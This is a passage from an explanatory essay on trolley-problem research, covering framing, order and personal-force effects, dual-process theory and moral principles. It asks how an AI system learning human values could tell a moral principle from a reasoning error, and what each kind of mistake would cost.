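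These results make a "no" after an assurance weaker evidence for a learner than it seems. The Bayesian calculation for the woman on the footbridge assumed that an assurance would cut a doubter's chance of refusing from 0.9 to 0.1. Either real assurances are much less effective than that, or only a small minority of people are doubters.

### Changing how many people die

Changing the facts can also change a verdict without exposing any mistake. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills bystanders. Most participants were confident that Harry should not kill 99 people to save 100. Participants were about evenly split over killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100.

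The first two plans each save one more person than they kill, so participants cannot have been judging by that difference alone. In a second study, participants gave nearly identical answers about killing one to save two, ten to save twenty and a hundred to save two hundred, so they seemed to be responding to the ratio.

This is how somebody would answer if, as in the earlier footbridge calculation, she treated killing a person as equivalent to *w* extra deaths. She would kill *K* people to save *N* only if *N* > *K*(1 + *w*), which is the same as *N*/*K* > 1 + *w*, so only the ratio matters. Philosophers call a view of this general kind *threshold deontology*. It holds that people have rights against being killed, but that these can be overridden when enough is at stake. Someone with such a view can refuse to kill one person to save five, and agree to do it to save a hundred, without making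 a mistake either time. The ratio of expected numbers of lives also accounted for the answers when Nelkin and colleagues replaced deaths that were certain with risks of death.

### Saving five or killing one

Wording is the easiest thing to change without changing the facts. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas, with the same outcomes, worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the answers. In the switch case, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the question described it as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one.

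Training in philosophy does not seem to protect people from the effects of wording. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease would kill 800 people, and participants chose between a program that would save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "saved" wording and 79% under the "die" wording. The figures for people with degrees in other subjects were 43% and 83%.

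Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposes a way to measure reliability from such results. If 32% choose the gamble under one wording and 79% under the other, there is a 47% chance that a randomly chosen person would have answered differently under the other wording. This figure is a minimum, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel each other out in the totals. Some framing effects are modest by this measure. In one experiment on lying to sell a faulty car, changing the order of the stories changed the share who thought it worse to cheat a friend than a stranger from 88% to 66%, so about 78% would have given the same answer in either order.

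The method measures error only if the wording is irrelevant, and sometimes it may not be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that, in the version with 600 people at risk, people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. Someone who reads the sentences this way has been told different things and may reasonably choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the effect of wording shrank when people had just seen a problem with the opposite wording. Still, a learner should check how people understood a sentence before treating their answers as inconsistent.

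### Which case comes first

In the same experiment, each participant judged a version of the switch case and one other case, in random order. For half the participants, the other case was pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the path of a runaway boxcar, and for the rest it was pulling a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor. All participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

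| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Size of the effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The effects were no smaller among those who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said their opinions about it were already stable. Professors specialising in ethics gave the two cases the same rating 26% of the time when the switch came first and 56% of the time when it came second, though there were only 99 of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, had found similar effects in an earlier sample. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, other researchers have since confirmed these findings. But Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order mattered in one series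 of dilemmas and had no major effect in two others.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their verdicts just as much.

Ratings of the push barely changed with order and stayed on the bad side of the scale, even though the verdict against pushing is the one people usually suspect of being an error. Approval of the switch was much less stable. People who judged it first rated it as fairly good, while people who had just judged a push or a drop rated it as slightly bad. The hospital program therefore kept the less stable verdict and discarded the more stable one. The stability of the refusal to push removes one reason for discarding it, but doesn't make it correct,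 since an alarm might be stable too.

### Where the line falls, and whether there is one

Two people can both give unstable answers but pose very different problems for a learner. Suppose Ana rates the switch 3 and the push 6 today, then 5 and 6 next week. Her rating of the switch has crossed the neutral point, but she still thinks the push is worse. Ben gives the same ratings as Ana today but rates both 6 next week, so he no longer sees any difference between them.

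We can roughly estimate how many people are like Ben from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data. Leaving out the 2% who rated the switch worse, 24% of people rated the push and the switch equally when the switch came first, and 45% did when the push came first. If putting the push first never makes anyone stop rating the two equally, then 24% would rate them equally in either order, 55% would rate them differently in either order, and 21% would rate them equally only when the push comes first.

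For the 55%, a learner has reason to record that something about the push matters to them, while staying unsure how much it matters or exactly which acts it rules out. For the 21%, it should be unsure whether they hold any such value. Averaging their answers would hide the problem by recording a weak objection for someone like Ben, who objects strongly to pushing on some days and not at all on others.

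Asking people to reflect made them less likely to give both cases the same rating. Across the push and trapdoor versions, 39% of those asked to reflect did so, compared with 54% of the rest. Those asked to reflect also judged the push and the trapdoor more harshly. The delay was much shorter than an hour of calm thought, but it moved people away from the verdict that the alarm explanation predicts.

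People's views about which features matter may be more stable than their verdicts. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* distinguishes the two, and Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reports that framing did not affect people's judgements of relevance. If so, a learner may do better to ask people whether it matters that they would be using someone than to infer the answer from a single verdict.

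### Asking the same person twice

These order effects all come from comparing groups, so they can't show how often one person would repeat her own verdict. Random lapses affect both groups alike, so they cannot create a difference between them. But a learner that serves one person needs to know how far to trust a single answer from her.

Suppose (with invented figures) that 10% of people change their verdict on the switch case when they are asked the same question a week later, and that 25% change it when the second session presents the push case first. An experimenter who ran only the second test would attribute all 25 points to order, though 10 of them would have occurred anyway. Experimenters should therefore repeat some questions to each person with nothing changed.

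Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined how unstable answers affect a learner. They cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on variability in moral judgements, and simulated people choosing between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. An *active learner* uses the answers so far to pick the question that should be most informative. This requires fewer questions if preferences are stable, but a misleading early answer also affects which questions come next.

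In one set of simulations, people made mistakes more often when two options were nearly equal in value. A standard active learner still learned faster than one that asked questions at random. In another set, the weights people gave to features varied from answer to answer, and active learning helped only if the variation was small. When people changed their values drastically partway through and the cases had many features, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. A learner that questions someone like Ben should therefore keep asking some random questions, including ones it has asked before.

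### Pushing by hand

Wording and order are easy to call morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton gives the even easier example of a speaker's accent, since nobody thinks turning a trolley becomes wrong if the person describing it has a Scottish accent. Physical contact is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it should matter. Calling its effect a bias takes a side in that disagreement, so it is a normative assumption.

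Psychologists call this feature *personal force*, meaning that the agent uses her own muscles to harm the victim. Joshua Greene and colleagues argued in 2009 that personal force and the intention to harm together make people reject sacrifices like the push. Bence Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries and reported in 2022 that personal force lowered approval in every cultural region they compared. If giving weight to personal force is an error, it is a common one, and a learner could not expect to correct it by pooling answers from different countries.

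The ratings Schwitzgebel and Cushman collected help to separate the effect of physical contact from the effect of using someone as a means. Averaged over both orders, people rated the push 5.3, the trapdoor 4.5 and the switch 3.7. The push and the trapdoor both use the victim's body to stop the boxcar, so the 0.8 difference between them mainly reflects contact. The trapdoor and the switch both involve a lever, and the 0.8 difference between them reflects, among other things, whether the victim's death is the means of saving the five. Each feature therefore seems to account for about half of the gap between the push and the switch.

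When also asked about each feature in general, about six in ten participants, philosophers and others alike, said that harming one person face to face to help several was morally the same as doing it less personally. Among the rest, more thought it *better* than thought it worse. Between 51% and 62% of each group said that using one person's death as a means was worse than causing it as a side effect. This view is the *doctrine of double effect*, which Foot discussed in the paper that introduced the tram case.

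So most people accept a principle that would justify the half of the gap that comes from using the man, but reject one that would justify the half that comes from contact. By their own standards, the first half looks like a value and the second like an error. This is about the best evidence that the trolley experiments offer a learner, though it concerns group averages. Nobody showed individual participants the conflict and asked which side they would revise. Some participants may also have thought that a push was more or less likely to work than a lever.

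The principles themselves are less trustworthy because acceptance of one varied with the case people had judged. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged the push accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had judged the trapdoor, although the doctrine treats the two cases identically. Some people seem to have felt strongly about the physical contact and then adopted a principle that happened to fit. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The later study found no such effect, with 59% accepting it when the switch came first and 62% when it came second. This is a good reason for a reconsideration test to start with the principles.

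### Judging a person, a robot and its programmers

The identity of the agent is another feature whose relevance people dispute, and it bears directly on what a machine should learn from human verdicts. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a version of the switch case in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it towards one. Each participant judged one of four agents:

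| Agent | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, who would program the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People held the repairman and the robot to much the same standard, but approved less once the story mentioned the engineers. Overall, the differences among the four groups are unlikely to be due to chance, but several individual comparisons are borderline, including the 8-point gap between what the repairman and the engineers should do. The experiment didn't include a push, so it doesn't show how people would judge a robot on the footbridge.

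The second and third rows are hard to classify. Every repair robot has programmers, so the extra sentence told participants little they couldn't have worked out, and the 9-point drop in permissibility could be a framing effect like the one produced by "saved" and "die". But the sentence may have drawn attention to something that matters. Chen and Xie suggest that people may be responding to the difference between a repairman making one tragic choice and engineers turning that choice into a rule for every future case, or that they may object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. In written explanations, 12.4% of participants who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots aren't moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without any mention of engineers.

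A learner would infer different preferences from the two explanations. If people object to making the sacrifice a standing rule, they might accept a robot that asks a human operator each time. If they object to machines making the decision, they might want the robot to stop the train some other way or leave the switch alone, even though they would want a repairman to throw it. Asking only what the repairman should do would reveal neither objection. Asking only what is permissible would not reveal them either, since 89 of the 1,002 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it.

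## Whether refusing to push is a reasoning error or a moral principle

Most people still refuse to push when an experimenter tells them that the push is certain to work, and the order of the questions hardly changes how they rate pushing. So either these people hold a value that forbids pushing, or an alarm overrides what they value, and their behaviour alone can't show which. Psychologists have tried to settle this by studying how people reach their verdict, and philosophers by looking for a principle that would justify it.

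### Two processes

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, has made the best-known case that refusing to push is a mistake. According to his *dual-process theory*, people judge moral dilemmas both through fast, automatic emotional reactions and through slow, deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction that usually overrides their reasoning. Throwing a switch sets off a much weaker reaction, so people count the lives and choose to save the five.

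Greene et al. (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, looked for these processes in the brain. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner. "Personal" dilemmas included the footbridge case and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. "Impersonal" ones included the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet. During the personal dilemmas, areas that earlier research had linked to emotion were more active, and areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to condemn one, as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

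In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues that overturned the timing result. Several of the personal dilemmas described a harm that had no good justification, and nearly everyone condemned it quickly, which made approval look slow by comparison. In dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm saves more people, both answers took about the same time.

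Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, also question the brain-scan evidence. The first study compared kinds of dilemma, so it could not show that people who would push and people who refuse use different parts of the brain. The areas involved also have many functions, so activity in one of them is weak evidence that a person is feeling an emotion.

A better test would be to interfere with one process and see which answers are affected. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) gave people a second task while they judged. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, participants watched a stream of digits and responded whenever they saw a 5. The distraction slowed down answers in favour of killing one person to save several, but not refusals. Answers in favour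 seem to have taken more effort, but they did not become any rarer.

Other attempts to interfere with deliberation have given mixed results. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that 543 people under time pressure chose the life-saving answer in 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait before answering. The difference was not significant, and its direction was opposite to what Greene's theory predicts. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that a distraction made people more reluctant to act at all, but no less sensitive to the consequences.

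Brain injuries provide some of the strongest evidence that emotion matters. Greene cites a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to produce emotional responses. These patients approved of sacrifices like the push about five times as often as healthy people did. The sample was small, but the difference was large, and it suggests that most people would push more readily if they felt less. But patients with this damage also tend to make poor decisions about their own money and relationships, so losing the feeling doesn't clearly improve a person's judgement.

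### A learned aversion to pushing

In 2013, Fiery Cushman proposed a more precise version of the theory, which Railton explains in *Moral Learning* (2017). It uses a distinction from reinforcement learning. A *model-based* learner predicts where each action will lead and values the action accordingly. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each kind of situation, based on past results, and doesn't look ahead. Railton's example of model-free behavior is flipping the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs on his way down to replace the dead bulb.

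A simple rule for updating a stored value *V* is

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*),

where *r* is how well the action turned out this time and *α* is how quickly the learner adjusts. Suppose that a girl starts with *V* = 0 for violent shoves, that *α* is 0.1, and that every shove she sees or takes part in turns out at −1. After 30 shoves, *V* is about −0.96. If the next shove saves several people and scores +1, *V* rises only to −0.76.

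On Cushman's account, a stored value like this makes pushing feel wrong on the footbridge, even to someone who predicts that pushing would lead to the better outcome. Most people have learned nothing bad about levers, so they throw the switch readily. Cushman and colleagues had already found that people dislike actions that merely look harmful. Their participants were averse to hammering on a trouser leg they knew held only a plastic pipe, and to firing a heavy fake gun at the experimenter's face.

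If Cushman is right, the refusal resembles both kinds of error. Stored values save effort, as many mental shortcuts do, and this one came from experiences that included no case like the footbridge. But following a stored value can also be wiser than calculating afresh. Someone who has learned never to read her partner's messages will probably do better than someone who decides whether to make an exception each time she is suspicious.

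Railton objects that stored values fade when they stop being useful. After a few weeks with a dead bulb, he would stop reaching for the light switch. Yet philosophers have thought about trolleys for decades, and most still find pushing much worse than throwing the switch. The objection is weaker than it looks, because these philosophers have only thought about the case. None of them has pushed anybody and seen it turn out well, so the updating rule gives little reason to expect their aversion to fade.

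### Why Greene distrusts the refusal

Greene doesn't argue that every emotional reaction is unreliable. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well in the conditions they were designed for, and a photographer who meets strange conditions should switch to manual. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The refusal to push comes from an automatic reaction.
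2. Automatic reactions are reliable only for problems with which we have enough experience, whether it reached us through our genes, our culture or our own lives.
3. We have little experience of problems like the footbridge.
4. So we should give the refusal little weight, and reason the case through instead.

The second step is plausible. A driver whose braking instincts come from dry roads can die by following them on ice. It would take what Greene calls a cognitive miracle for an untrained instinct to give the right answer.

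The third step is harder to assess because it depends on how we describe the case. Nobody has much experience of stopping trolleys with bodies, but people have long experience of killing an innocent person to benefit others, and most societies have concluded that it should be very hard to justify. People have no special training in reasoning deliberately about strange cases either. Someone who reasons about the footbridge still has to start from some judgement about what matters, such as that five deaths are worse than one.

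Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman offered a different kind of support in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). A *veil of ignorance* hides from people which position they will occupy, so that they choose impartially. In one of the paper's dilemmas, participants imagined having an equal chance of being the man on the footbridge or any one of the five people on the track, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the ordinary version, and approved of pushing more often than people who had judged only that version.

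Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, the exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities and a question about self-driving cars. The researchers also checked that the effect did not come just from thinking about probabilities or repeating an earlier answer. These results are the best evidence that some people give up their refusal to push when they adopt a standpoint they find fair.

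But if the exercise justifies the push, it also justifies killing the healthy man in Thomson's Transplant case. If you had an equal chance of being any of the six people in that case, letting the surgeon take the man's organs would cut your risk of death by exactly as much as the push does on the footbridge. Someone who still thinks the surgeon may not operate must hold that the veil leaves something out, such as a person's claim to his own body, and the man on the footbridge has that claim too. Greene could reply that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons did this, but that harm doesn't explain what is wrong with one secret operation. John Rawls, who made the veil famous, denied that people behind it should assume equal chances.

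### When the life-saving answer comes first

If people refuse to push because they react with alarm before they can think, those who end up favouring the push should usually refuse at first. Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this prediction in four studies. Participants first answered each dilemma under time pressure while holding something else in memory. They then had unlimited time to think before giving a final answer.

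In more than 70% of the cases where people's final answer was to save the larger number, they had given the same answer at first. People may reason a little even in a hurry, since comparing five with one takes hardly any time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person who calms down and thinks will typically move from refusing to pushing.

The number of lives at stake also influences people who refuse. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) compared ordinary dilemmas with altered versions in which refusing also led to the better outcome. People who refused were less confident in the ordinary versions than in the altered ones, even when a second task made it hard to deliberate. They seem to have noticed quickly that refusing led to the worse outcome in the ordinary versions, but they refused anyway.

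Bago and De Neys conclude that people have competing intuitions of different strengths. Greene argues that the footbridge case is too unusual for automatic reactions to be reliable. If the wish to save the five is also automatic, his argument gives us a reason to distrust that wish as well as the refusal to push.

### What pushing reveals about a person

The error account also predicts that people who get past the alarm should be those who care most about everyone's welfare. Guy Kahane and colleagues tested this in four studies, reported in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good* (2015). People who approved of sacrifices like the push scored higher on a measure of psychopathy and were more tolerant of unethical conduct in business. They also gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no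 more likely than others to think people should make large sacrifices for strangers in distant countries.

Pushing can therefore come from a weak objection to harm as well as from a strong wish to help. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* makes the same distinction and links the life-saving answer to lower concern for others. Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that a single score for approving of sacrifices mixes these two sources, and that separating them shows that part of the willingness to sacrifice does reflect concern for the greater good. Both sides can be right, so a learner that sees only that someone would push can't tell whether she overcame an objection to harm or never had one.

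Railton thinks people who refuse are sensitive to this. He thinks people imagine a scene from several points of view and ask themselves how the act would feel, how it would look to others and whether they could defend it afterwards. They do this so quickly that they experience only the result, a sense that something would be wrong with a person who could push. On this reading, the refusal comes from model-based learning and draws on years of learning about people.

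He tested the idea with new cases in his introductory ethics classes. In *Loop*, the side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley would still reach the five if a large man's body did not stop it. In *Beckon*, you can save the five by beckoning to a large man, who can't see the trolley and will step in front of it. In *Wave*, you wave to the five, who step to safety, but another man also sees you and steps into the trolley's path. In *Bus*, a suicide bomber is rushing at the closing doors of a crowded bus. You can keep the bomb outside by pushing a large man, who is getting off beside you, onto the bomber. The man and the bomber will die, and five passengers will live.

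| Case | Do you use your own force on the man? | Do you need him to save the five? | Students who said you should act | Would trust a friend less for acting | Would trust a friend more for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% | 26% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | not asked | not asked |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% | 0% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% | 20% |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 79% | 0% |
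| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% | 41% |

Railton says these informal polls are no substitute for experiments. About 30 to 45 students answered each question, so the 42% for Beckon is compatible with an even split. The larger differences are still informative. Waving and beckoning are almost the same movement, yet twice as many students approved of waving. Most students also approved of a violent shove on the bus. A simple aversion to shoving would not produce either result, although Cushman could reply that people also learn an aversion to luring others into danger.

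About four in ten students said that they should push the man off the footbridge, but none would trust a friend more for doing it, and nearly eight in ten would trust the friend less. If the same students answered both questions, at least one in five said they should push the man but would trust a friend less for doing so.

This gives us a reason to care about the reluctance to push, since we depend on other people's good will as well as on their choices. It doesn't show that pushing is wrong. A surgeon who can cut into a child without flinching may be colder than most of us and still be right to operate. Railton accepts this, and at the end of one term 56% of his students favoured pushing. But he denies that people who hesitate are merely obeying a habit.

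If he is right, a learner should record a value about people's character and be careful about where it applies that value. Railton's students reacted differently when he asked how to program self-driving cars, a choice that doesn't reveal anyone's character. At first only 38% would have the car swerve into a wall and kill its rider to save five pedestrians. About two-thirds had imagined the scene from inside the car. After the students learned this, 57% agreed to the swerve, and a week later 63% did. Opinions about the footbridge case have changed much more slowly.

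### Trading civilians for soldiers

The footbridge dilemma allows only two answers, so it can't show whether a person who refuses to push is weighing one life against five or following an absolute rule against pushing. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed a dilemma with answers in between in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*.

The researchers showed 1,745 American adults 21 scenarios in which country A is certain to win a war against country B. Country A can go on fighting with conventional weapons, which will kill millions of soldiers, or bomb B's civilians until B surrenders. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. In the basic version, the civilians opposed the war and both armies consist of conscripts. The numbers differed between scenarios, and the researchers asked participants to choose the combination of deaths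 that felt morally right.

They then checked whether each person's choices were consistent. Here are two of the scenarios, with the options written as survivors:

| | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved, in millions) |
|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| Scenario 2 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose someone picks (0, 6) in the first scenario and (1, 3) in the second. Her first choice implies that (0, 6) is at least as good as (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) because a million more soldiers live. Her second choice implies that (1, 3) is at least as good as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6) for the same reason. She has ranked (0, 6) both above and below (1, 3). Economists call the rule against such loops, of any length, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. A person whose choices obey it behaves as if she had one stable ranking of the outcomes and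 always picked the best available.

A person could break the rule up to 152 times in the 21 scenarios, and simulated people who chose at random broke it a median of 61 times. In the basic version, 71% of the real participants never broke it. Someone who always spared every civilian would easily be consistent, but 64% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and 59% of those people never broke the rule.

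People also adjusted their compromises to morally relevant facts. They sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers or when the civilians had supported the war, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people can intuitively weigh moral values against each other, and that neither a rigid alarm nor conscious reasoning could produce these answers.

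The conclusion about conscious reasoning is too strong. The researchers argue that a person would have to keep track of hundreds of comparisons to stay consistent by thinking. But someone who always chose to spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers would be consistent, apart from rounding, because that choice always gives the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Most participants can't have used this rule, since their answers changed with how many civilians would die for each soldier saved, but some may have used another simple one.

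Greene could also reply that the alarm may never have gone off, because nobody in the war dilemma lays hands on a civilian. But the experiment does show that refusing to sacrifice the few for the many can be part of a stable system of trade-offs.

Consistency is still a low standard for a value, because someone who counted a foreigner's life as a tenth of a compatriot's could pass the test perfectly. The experiment removes one reason for calling the refusal a mistake, that people who refuse must be confused about their own priorities, but it doesn't address the other reasons.

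### Four principles that would justify refusing

The refusal to push would have better support if it followed from a principle that also gives acceptable answers in other cases. Philosophers have proposed several, but Greene et al. doubted that any such principle exists, because each proposal seems to fail in some variant of the case.

The *doctrine of double effect* allows a person to cause a death as a foreseen side effect of doing enough good, but not as a means to it, so it permits throwing the switch and forbids the push. Wave and Beckon are a good test because the gestures are so similar. The doctrine permits waving, since the man's death plays no part in saving the five, and forbids beckoning, since without him nothing would stop the trolley. Most of Railton's students agreed with both verdicts.

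The doctrine has a well-known weakness, however. A person who pushes the man needs his body to stop the trolley, but she doesn't strictly need him to die, and she would be delighted if he got up unhurt. Read literally, the doctrine might then permit the push.

A *ban on using people as means* avoids this difficulty, because it forbids using the man's body without his consent, whether or not anybody wants him dead. Bus is a hard case for the ban, because 70% of Railton's students would push the large man, even though he would have been safe on the pavement and you use his body to block the bomber. Railton suggests that people see this as a group defending itself against a common threat. A defender of the ban could say that the students were wrong, or she could add an exception for group self-defence. If she adds the exception, she has to explain why the five workmen and the man on the footbridge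 don't form such a group too.

On Thomson's 1985 rights-based account, a bystander may redirect a threat from five people to one, provided that the means he uses do not themselves infringe an important right of that person. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights, whereas throwing a switch, considered apart from what the trolley then does, infringes nobody's. Loop is a problem for the first two principles because the man's body has to stop the trolley, as in the bridge case, yet 90% of Railton's students would still divert it. Thomson's account permits diverting the trolley, since the bystander only throws a switch. She thought that an extra stretch of track could hardly make a great moral difference.

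Her account depends on judging the means separately from the killing. But the man on the side track also has a right not to be killed, and one could reasonably ask why it matters so much that the bystander would kill him by turning a railway switch.

Thomson later came to share this doubt. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. She argued that morality does not require him to give up his life for five strangers, but that if he would not do so, he cannot decently sacrifice someone else's life for them. Removing the third option doesn't give him a right to kill the other person, so he must leave the switch alone. She made an exception for the trolley's driver, who will himself kill the five unless he steers away.

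Railton's questions about self-driving cars test Thomson's premise, although a car resembles the trolley driver more than the bystander. 82% of students wanted the car to save the five when swerving would kill a pedestrian, but at first only 38% wanted this when it would kill the rider. Many were willing to sacrifice the pedestrian but not the rider while they pictured themselves in the car. When Railton drew their attention to their point of view, they became more willing to sacrifice the rider. They could equally have kept their first answer about the rider and stopped sacrificing the pedestrian, which is the direction Thomson took.

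Her later view treats the two trolley cases alike by rejecting the switch as well as the push. This matters for telling values from errors because people who approve of the switch but reject the push might be mistaken about the switch. A psychologist who explains only why they refuse to push has assumed that their approval of the switch needs no explanation.

### What a fact about the process can prove

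All the theories of how people reach the verdict could be true while the refusal is correct, or false while it is mistaken. Greene et al. said as much in 2001, when they called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". To get from a psychological finding to a criticism of the refusal, we need a further premise:

1. People object to pushing partly because it involves physical force.
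2. Physical force makes no moral difference.
3. So their objection rests partly on something that makes no moral difference.

Experiments can establish the first statement, but the second is a normative assumption. If we assume instead that killing someone with your own hands is worse than killing them from a distance, the same experiments show that people are responding to something important.

The philosopher Selim Berker pressed this objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), arguing that once we know which features people respond to when they refuse to push, and have decided which of those features matter, it makes no difference whether the response was emotional or which part of the brain produced it. Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise but replies that some are easy to accept. For example, if research shows that a defendant's race influences jurors,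 we don't need a theory of justice to conclude that something has gone wrong.

That is a fair reply about race, because hardly anyone defends a juror who convicts on that basis. The premise about physical force has less support. About four in ten of the people Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked did not accept it.

A general preference for slow thinking can't replace the premise. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it an error to assume that deliberate reasoning is correct by definition. People can reason carefully from a bad starting point or to excuse what they already wanted to do. We trust slow thinking in arithmetic because we can check the answers independently, but in the footbridge case the only available check is another moral judgement.

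### The five standards applied

The possible standards of error give different results on this evidence:

| Standard | What it returns | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False factual belief | Value | More than half of people refuse even when told that the push is certain to work, and the refusal of anyone who believes this does not depend on a factual mistake |
| Conflict with an accepted principle | Value for some people, error for others | A person who accepts a ban on using people has no conflict. A person who, after seeing the conflict, keeps only the principle of fewest deaths has made an error |
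| Full information and good reasoning | No answer | Different ways of reflecting have moved people in different directions |
| Suspect origin | Error, but only with Greene's premises | An automatic reaction to physical force would have to cause the refusal, and physical force would have to be morally irrelevant |
| Moral fact | No answer | The refusal is an error if only outcomes matter and correct if people have rights against being used. The experiments do not bear on which is true |

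The first result is "value" partly by default, since under that standard an alarm is never an error. Evidence about reflection does not settle the third, because different kinds of reflection move people in different directions. Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance makes people more willing to push, and a term of introductory ethics seems to do the same. But people whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect before answering judged pushing more harshly, and Thomson, after thinking about the problem for more than thirty years, was less willing to sacrifice one person for five than when she began. To choose one of these procedures as the right way to idealise somebody, we would need a reason that did not depend on the answer it gives.

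The refusal to push counts as an error for people in general only under the standard of suspect origins, and the evidence for that standard's first premise has weakened since 2001. The original reaction times were misleading, the effects of distraction are inconsistent, and many people who favour pushing do so immediately. Even if Greene is right about physical force, a learner would have reason to discard only the part of the refusal that physical force explains, and the objection to using the man would remain.

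## Acting when the sorting is uncertain

A learner may have to give advice before anyone has settled whether refusing to push reflects a moral principle or a reasoning error. It then has to consider how probable each explanation is and how much harm it would do by acting on the wrong one.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.6 that the woman's refusal expresses a value and 0.4 that it is an error. Recording an error as a value would cost 10, and so would discarding a value as an error. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The learner could do any of these:

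- Record the refusal as a value, which costs 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.
- Discard it as an error, which costs 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- Ask her a question that she answers correctly 80% of the time, and follow her answer. This costs 0.2 × 10 = 2, plus the price of asking.

The price includes her time, her irritation and any harm from the delay. If it comes to less than 2, the learner should ask.

If she answered correctly only 60% of the time, the learner would gain nothing by asking. It would lose an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 by following her answer, plus the penalty for asking. Even if she said the refusal was an error, her answer would only shift the learner's odds from 60–40 in favour of a value to even, which is no reason to change its decision.

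The two mistakes will rarely be equally harmful. If discarding a real value causes a loss of *D* and recording an error causes a loss of *E*, the learner should record the refusal whenever its probability of being a value is above *E*/(*D* + *E*). When the losses are equal, this threshold is one half. Suppose the learner will help run a hospital, where discarding a real constraint could kill somebody, so *D* is 100 while *E* is still 10. The threshold falls to about 9%. If the refusal has a 60% probability of being a value, the expected loss from recording it is still 4, but the expected loss from discarding it is now 60.

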